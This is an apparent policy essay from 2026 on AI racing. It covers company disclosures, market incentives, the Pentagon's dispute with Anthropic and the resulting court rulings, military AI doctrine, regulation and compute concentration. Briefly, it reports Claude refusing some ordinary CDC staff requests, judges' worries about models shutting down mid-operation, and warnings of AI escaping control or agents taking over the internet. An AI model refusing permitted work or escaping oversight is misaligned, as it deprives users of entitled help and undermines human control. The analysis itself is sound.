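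The game shows very little about real firms. Its players had no customers, regulators or staff who might resign. More importantly, a setback hurts only the reckless winner, so the game leaves out the hazard externality, which is central to the racing argument. Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a new round only 22% of the time. The human results fit Fudenberg and Koh's idea that restraint depends on what a rival does, but the results of many other games would fit it too.

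### What large companies disclose

If companies took the dangers of racing seriously, they might be expected to mention them to investors and the public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for 24 AI risks in public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the largest 100, 32% did not acknowledge any of the risks, and none acknowledged racing or the centralisation of power, which experts in the team's earlier study had rated among the most severe.

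Only 13 of the largest 100 companies build general-purpose AI, and we wouldn't expect companies that don't, such as Nestlé and Saudi Aramco, to warn shareholders about a race to build AGI. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the researchers chose it.

The 13 developers, which include Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are more informative. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged that it can act against human goals. Companies have an obvious reason to discuss discrimination because it is already illegal in many countries, whereas no court has yet held a company liable for harm from a misaligned superintelligence. The researchers collected most of the documents in early 2026, before the summer's calls for a slowdown. The study shows that large companies say little about the worst AI risks when nobody requires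 them to, but it does not measure how carefully they build AI, since a company can work on a risk without writing about it.

### Customers, liability and reputation

The usual reply to the racing argument is that unsafe products are bad for business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this with one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves each agency money, but its mistakes, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, lead to fines or a damaged reputation. The developer and the agencies can all pay for extra safety training. The developer's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training suits its needs better but helps only that agency.

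In this model, competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But competition also lowers their profits, which can leave less money for safety overall. The developer pays for some safety training even if it isn't liable for accidents, because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

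But the developer has to bargain over the price, so it receives only part of the value that its safety work creates. Suppose the agencies pay a subscription and still do some safety training themselves. The developer then does only a fraction of the training that would maximise the industry's profit:

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

where φ is its share of the bargaining power and ρ measures how well its training carries over to the agencies' needs. If both are one half, the developer does a quarter as much as would be best for the industry. A minimum standard would raise its spending, but a very strict one could drive it out of the market.

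Tsoy's result supports the view that markets reward developers for fixing everyday faults, but too little. It does not test the racing argument, because the main model has a single developer and the only competition is among its customers. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Reputation can also influence a company through the people it wants to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. After a few had done so, he says, those companies nearly always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. His evidence is his own experience, and this kind of pressure works best for practices that recruits can see before they join, such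 as the use of outside evaluators, and less well for those they can't, such as how many chips the safety team gets.

The law can also lead a company to consider harm to others. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's status as a public benefit corporation obliges it to weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects. This obligation lets its directors accept a costly delay, but it doesn't specify how much they should give up.

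The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contains evidence for both sides. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities in 2025, and most of these commitments were voluntary. But Bengio and colleagues warn that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risks.

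Liability gives companies a strong reason to prevent harm they could afford to pay for, but a much weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so if its AI caused $10 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the harm, even if every victim sued and won.

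## Do governments and militaries restrain the companies or add to the danger?

Governments can make AI companies take more account of the harm they cause, by changing liability law, inspecting models or stopping a release. But governments also buy AI, sometimes for war, and their leaders may want to use it in ways the developer refuses to allow. In 2026 the US government acted as both regulator and customer, and its biggest disputes were with Anthropic.

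### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

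The military's terms of use allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Only the contract imposed these limits. Once the military had a model running, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic therefore had less control over Claude there than a landlord has over a tenant's AI, because a landlord can cut the power.

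In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for its three million staff, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. In his AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days.

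Anthropic had a different reason for each exclusion. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows uses that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain records on millions of people and not have enough staff to read them, but with AI it could read them all.

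Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

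Amodei refused. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI was said to have agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

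Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic was a much bigger threat to the company than the loss of its military contract. The contract was worth at most an average of $25 million a quarter, while Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the military, and Anthropic runs Claude on their chips. Taken literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government owns little AI compute, but it could have cut Anthropic off from most of it by threatening the owners' other business.

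### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. They have gone in opposite directions.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's ban | 8 April: the court refused to pause the designation |
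| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin struck down the designation and both bans | 25 September: the court upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin's March injunction restored the earlier position but left the Pentagon free to use other contractors, as Semafor noted. By August she had seen the government's records, in which the whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote it after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans, and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

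On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials were also discussing how agencies could use Claude Mythos, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic had kept from the public. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and that this violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She also found that section 3252 did not give Hegseth the power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

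A week later Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Judge Lin had ruled on only one of the two designations, and the other was still in force, so Michael's statement did not defy the ruling.

The D.C. Circuit then upheld that other designation. Its majority found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April, the court had refused to pause the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation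 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November. He thinks it probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's ruling protects the company's business with other agencies and its non-military business with defence contractors.

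### Whether a supplier should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that officials accountable to the public should decide how to conduct a war. A supplier that can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

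Michael said that during the negotiations, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. A commander under missile attack would be unlikely to have time for such a call. The government also pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some staff requests in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

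Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Restrictions that a developer trains into a model stay in it wherever it runs, so this worry applies even if Anthropic has no remote switch. Government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware.

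But every developer's models are opaque, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it. The risk of refusal also has a benefit, because Forethought's safeguards against AI-enabled coups depend on military AI that won't carry out illegal orders. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the sort of danger the law was written for, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

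The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it may do, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from trading with Anthropic. The argument also assumes that the law already sets the right limits, which Anthropic disputes on surveillance. Congress could settle that question by writing limits into law, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have to decide what the military may do with AI.

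Anthropic's refusal probably restrained the Pentagon very little. By 11 September the department expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). When several developers have similar ability, a government can choose the one that asks for the fewest conditions. A monopolist's refusal would have restrained the Pentagon far more, but it would also have given one company the veto over military operations that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking.

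### Why a military may accept more risk

In his January memo, Hegseth says that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He tells the armed forces to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

The memo turns this view into rules:

- The military should have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a supplier's ability to do this is a "primary procurement criterion".
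- Teams on seven priority projects must report every month on how quickly they deploy AI. One project covers AI agents for battle management, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.
- A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not set by statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".
- Officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".

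These rules push developers to release models quickly, because a company that delayed a model for more testing could lose military sales to one that did not. They also leave less time for the military's own tests. Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

A defence ministry can have understandable reasons to think this way. Its soldiers may die if the enemy has better systems, while some of the harm from a faulty weapon falls on foreigners. Suppose an untested targeting system would save 1,000 of a country's soldiers in a war, but its faults would kill 2,000 foreign civilians. Someone who valued all lives equally would not use it. A ministry that gave foreign civilians a quarter of the weight would count 500 deaths against 1,000 and go ahead. (These numbers are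 invented.)

Loss of control is different, because a military AI that escaped human control would also threaten the country that built it. Officials who still put speed first must think that such a failure is unlikely, or that falling behind would be about as bad. The memo gives no estimate of either risk.

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that seeing AI development as a race helps create one. When one country speeds up to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and speeds up too. Commanders then face pressure to hand decisions to AI because it reacts faster than people. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Arbel and Tokson also think that talk of a race gives AI companies an excuse to neglect safety.

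Their argument does not show that a military can safely ignore its rivals. A country whose enemy has autonomous drones may need some way to respond at the same speed. But that is a reason to adopt particular systems quickly, not to treat safety tests as obstacles across a whole department.

### Maven and the Minab strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic. Maven, a targeting system that runs on Palantir's software, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

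How much AI contributed is still disputed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. If the intelligence was out of date, people might have chosen the same target without AI, but a slower process might have given someone time to notice the mistake.

The total number of strikes cannot show how carefully people reviewed any one of them. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once. If 100 teams had shared the targets equally, each would have had about two and a half hours per target, and people could have done some of the checking before the war.

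Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks its model. If a person did approve the strike, Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied, because it allows AI to suggest targets to people. Even if the Pentagon had permanently accepted both exclusions, they might not have prevented the strike.

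### The government as regulator

While the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on AI, other parts of the government added some. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require developers to have a licence. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what can be sent abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July.

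OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The request is some evidence that the June action was not further punishment for Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon.

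Nobody outside the government can properly judge its reasons, because it has kept the framework secret. As of early November, it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Without published criteria, companies cannot know in advance what would get a model blocked, and the public cannot tell whether officials are responding to danger or to politics. Still, the June action showed that the US government can take a frontier model off the market without a new law from Congress.

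The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is more open but more modest. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December, the White House announced that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

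The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They include all five of the leading developers whose compute Epoch AI estimated, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which own much of the hardware those developers use. Leaving out the hardware owners makes sense if the danger comes from training and using models, since a company that rents out hardware usually has little say over either. But the accord covers only how companies manage safety and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

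Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the three main proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go beyond this:

| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | What it controls |
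|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary framework, details secret | Access: the government sees leading models before release |
| Export controls | Used against two Anthropic models in June | Release: the government can force a company to withdraw a model |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, first deadline on 31 December | Safety process: internal teams, outside auditors and internal controls |
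| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Not law | Release: the government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Not law | Release: advanced models would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Safety process, release and speed |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that deals directly with racing, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet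 within 6 to 12 months, which would be before those measures applied.

Trump may also oppose all three proposals. In early November he said he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

### How the Chinese state directs compute

Chinese companies own most of their country's AI compute, but the state strongly influences which chips they buy and where they install them. Since 2022, the national "East Data, West Computing" programme has steered data centres towards western provinces with cheaper land and power. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese-made AI chips. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that some local governments were cutting power bills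 by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips.

The Chinese state also controls the release of AI products. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules cover some ordinary safety problems, but they also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer refusing the army's terms and then winning in court, as Anthropic did in San Francisco.

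The Chinese government's preference for domestic chips may have slowed the country's leading developers, because many Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's. If so, the state held its companies back, but mainly to make the country less dependent on American technology. It would have good reason to remove that restraint once domestic chips were good enough, whether or not the models had become safer.

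### Whether public power checked private power

The US government both checked the companies and served its own ends. One test for telling these apart is whether it would have treated a more agreeable company the same way. The accord applies the same terms to all six companies, so it looks like a real, though weak, check. The export controls stopped two models for nearly three weeks, but because the criteria are secret, it is impossible to know whether the government would have treated another company's models the same way.

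The supply-chain designation is the clearest case of a government using its power over a company to get what it wanted. The judges in Washington accepted the government's security reasons, but even if they were right, the designation's aim was to remove limits on how the military used AI, and it did nothing to make Anthropic's models safer for the public. Hegseth's order to contractors went further, but Lin's court stopped it from threatening Anthropic's supply of compute.

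All three proposals in Congress would give more power to the Commerce Department, which made Anthropic withdraw its models in June. That could reduce the danger from companies but still leave the government free to favour the companies it likes. Much would depend on whether the law set public rules for when the regulator could block a model, so that a company could challenge a decision in court and a judge could check the reasons.

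## Does a lead in computing power become a lasting lead in AI?

The biggest AI companies have far more chips than anyone else. Their power, and any rules made to restrain it, matter more if they can stay ahead. If others can match their models within months on much less hardware, owning most of the world's AI compute gives only a short lead.

### Capabilities become cheap

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to train a model of a given capability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Training it in 100 days would need about 50,000 H100-equivalents now and 1,400 in two years, which is fewer than Britain's public research machines already have.

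Models also become cheaper to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was much faster than the average.

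Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found costs falling 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slower rate, something that costs $100 today would cost about $3 in three years.

The sceptics' best new evidence comes from Anthropic, which spends billions on chips. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A run of that size would take 100 days on about 4% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Chinese companies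 owned about a million H100-equivalents at that time, enough for 20 such runs at once.

These figures are bad for plans to supervise AI through training compute. The draft treaty for an international project would require approval for models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, but most of the 2026 Claude models used at most a tenth of that. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the figures include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replies that the figures cover only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more compute. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, a lower threshold could still cover those models.

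### How far behind the followers are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days each major open-weight model lagged behind closed models. He counted from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a common index to the day anyone could download the open-weight model.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
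| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

The lag grows between releases, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was 93 days behind by 3 December. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, gives a similar lag of two to five months. In one web-design test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although its list price was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable.

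The open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Moonshot has kept up despite being based in China, which has perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If the number of chips alone determined how good models are, Chinese models should be much more than three months behind.

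The lag between public models understates the real lag, because companies finish models before they release them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's newly published charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Outsiders don't know what Chinese companies are holding back either, but an open-weight developer that wants users has less reason to delay a release.

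The measured size of a lead also depends on the tests used. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, since each benchmark suits the models of its time. An old test can make a follower appear to have caught up with the leader because both models get nearly everything right.

### Catching up without overtaking

A follower that takes three months to match the leader's current level is still three months behind if the leader has kept improving. Falling costs give more people access to old capabilities, but they also make the leader's own research cheaper.

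A lead in chips translates into a lead in time. Suppose a leader trains with ten times as many chips as a follower and both use the same methods. Each year, better methods make each chip six times as effective and both developers triple their chips, so each one's effective compute grows 18-fold. The follower reaches the leader's present level after about ten months, but by then the leader is again ten times ahead. The lead stays at about ten months for as long as the leader keeps its tenfold advantage in chips.

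At the same rates, a lag of three months corresponds to only a twofold difference in effective compute. The gap between American and Chinese fleets is much larger, and there are several possible explanations for the mismatch. Moonshot's training runs may be nearly as big as Anthropic's, which is plausible if 50,000 chips are enough. Followers can also copy published methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, so they don't have to find out for themselves what works. Or the real lag may be longer than three months, counting unreleased models.

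Sharing methods does not remove the advantage of having more chips. A method that triples efficiency gives a developer with a million chips the equivalent of two million more, while one with 100,000 gains the equivalent of 200,000. The ratio between them stays at ten to one, but the larger developer gains ten times as much extra capacity for experiments or customers.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

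The final training run is a small part of a frontier developer's spending on computing. At $2.50 an hour per H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $300 million, roughly 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that spending must have gone to serving customers, running experiments and doing other research.

Compute may still matter a lot even if methods matter more than training compute, because researchers discover better methods by testing ideas on chips, and most ideas fail. A laboratory with only enough compute for the final training run would have to wait for someone else to find the method. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, in the same article that says algorithmic progress has dominated. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* goes further, saying that "compute scaling is the key to AI progress",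 although it also counts new algorithms and data as important.

A developer with more chips also has an advantage in inference, because it can run more AI agents than a rival whose model is equally good. Cheaper inference helps the smaller developer serve its customers, but the larger one can use the same savings to run more agents.

### When AI does the research

The value of chips could rise sharply once AI does much of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress in methods is proportional to

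(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under the formula, a developer with ten times as much research compute as another, but the same number of equally good researchers, advances about 2.8 times as fast. If AI does all the research, ten times the chips also run ten times as many AI researchers, so the same developer advances ten times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and the formula leaves out copying and the chance that good ideas become harder to find. But it shows why a lead that used to stay constant might start to grow.

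AI is already good at part of this work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results on eight research tasks, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested planned each experiment, and a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code on a single H100. The coding agent was the same every time. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

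The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed a little under half as much computing time to reach the same score. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Each attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human.

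Other results from the same experiment are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up, so models have mostly become faster at reaching good results. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no idea new to the literature in 540 submissions from 18 models, though the human experts produced none either. Real research rarely comes with a score that updates within minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

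Judging which safety research is worth doing may be harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already compared. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for a coin toss. Companies may therefore be able to use chips to build stronger models before they can use them to produce good safety research.

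Better experimental judgement could help either side. A follower can rent Opus 5.5 and waste less of its scarce computing power, so selling a model publicly narrows the gap in skill. But the company that built the model has many more chips to use it on and may keep a better one for its own staff. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38% and it cost 53% more to run, although the efficiency gain could be due to chance. If the gain is real, a developer with plenty of inference compute can also get more from its experiments. The tests used one chip at a time, so they are weak evidence of how much a company with a million chips would gain.

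### Whether research is already speeding up

METR, a testing organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

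The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate. Anthropic said the missing information could help other developers go faster, which suggests it sees secrecy about methods as part of its lead.

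Tadepalli disputes METR's 80% figure. If AI makes each researcher more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and some of the faster progress then comes from that extra compute. He attributes less than half of the faster progress to AI itself, and concludes that rules limiting research compute would do more good than METR's figure implies. Both explanations favour companies with many chips, because AI systems that do research need chips just as experiments do.

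People also disagree about what happens next. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that if the trend continues, full recursive self-improvement would arrive in less than a year, meaning AI systems would build better AI systems without people. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

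So far, open-weight models are not falling further behind the frontier, at least in days. Moonshot's latest model was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 for the one before. The lag should be growing if faster research is already giving the leaders a growing lead. But the frontier now advances more each day. If it is moving twice as fast, a three-month lag today represents as much improvement as a six-month lag did before. The public figures are therefore consistent with a somewhat widening capability gap, and they cannot rule out a much wider gap between unreleased models.

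### How concentrated compute could become

OpenAI and Anthropic together used probably 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen if they kept growing faster than everyone else. Suppose the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year, so after t years it is

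20% × (4/3)^t

| Years from the start | Two developers' share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

If the two developers' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles about every 2.4 years (log 2 ÷ log (4/3)), reaching 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. The trend has to end within about five and a half years, because after that the two would need more than all the compute in the world. Their share could also grow faster at first. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year of data, and at that rate the two developers would reach 40% in 1.6 years and 80% in 3.2 if their own compute still quadrupled each year.

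A lack of money is most likely to stop this growth. While the two have a small share of the world's computing power, they can grow by renting chips that others would have used. Once they use most of the supply, they can quadruple their computing power only if the world's total nearly quadruples. Companies' spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the construction. Epoch AI estimates that even with better chips each year, fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double annually. Just doubling each year would take it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of today's world output. Investors could pay for that only if AI were already making the whole economy grow much faster.

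If it hasn't, the leading developers will have to grow more slowly. Companies would still make progress by adding chips and improving their methods. Europe 2031 forecasts that annual growth in the world's compute, measured in gigawatts, will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. It assumes the United States will have a bit less than 70% of the total by then, China about 15% and Europe about 5%.

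Slower growth in the world's stock of AI computing power could make a lead in hardware last longer. When the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old, and a newcomer with enough money can buy enough to join the leaders, as xAI did with Colossus. If the stock grew by only a quarter, a fifth of it would be new, and a newcomer would have to outbid the existing companies for a much smaller supply or rent from them.

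### Which dangers depend on a lasting lead

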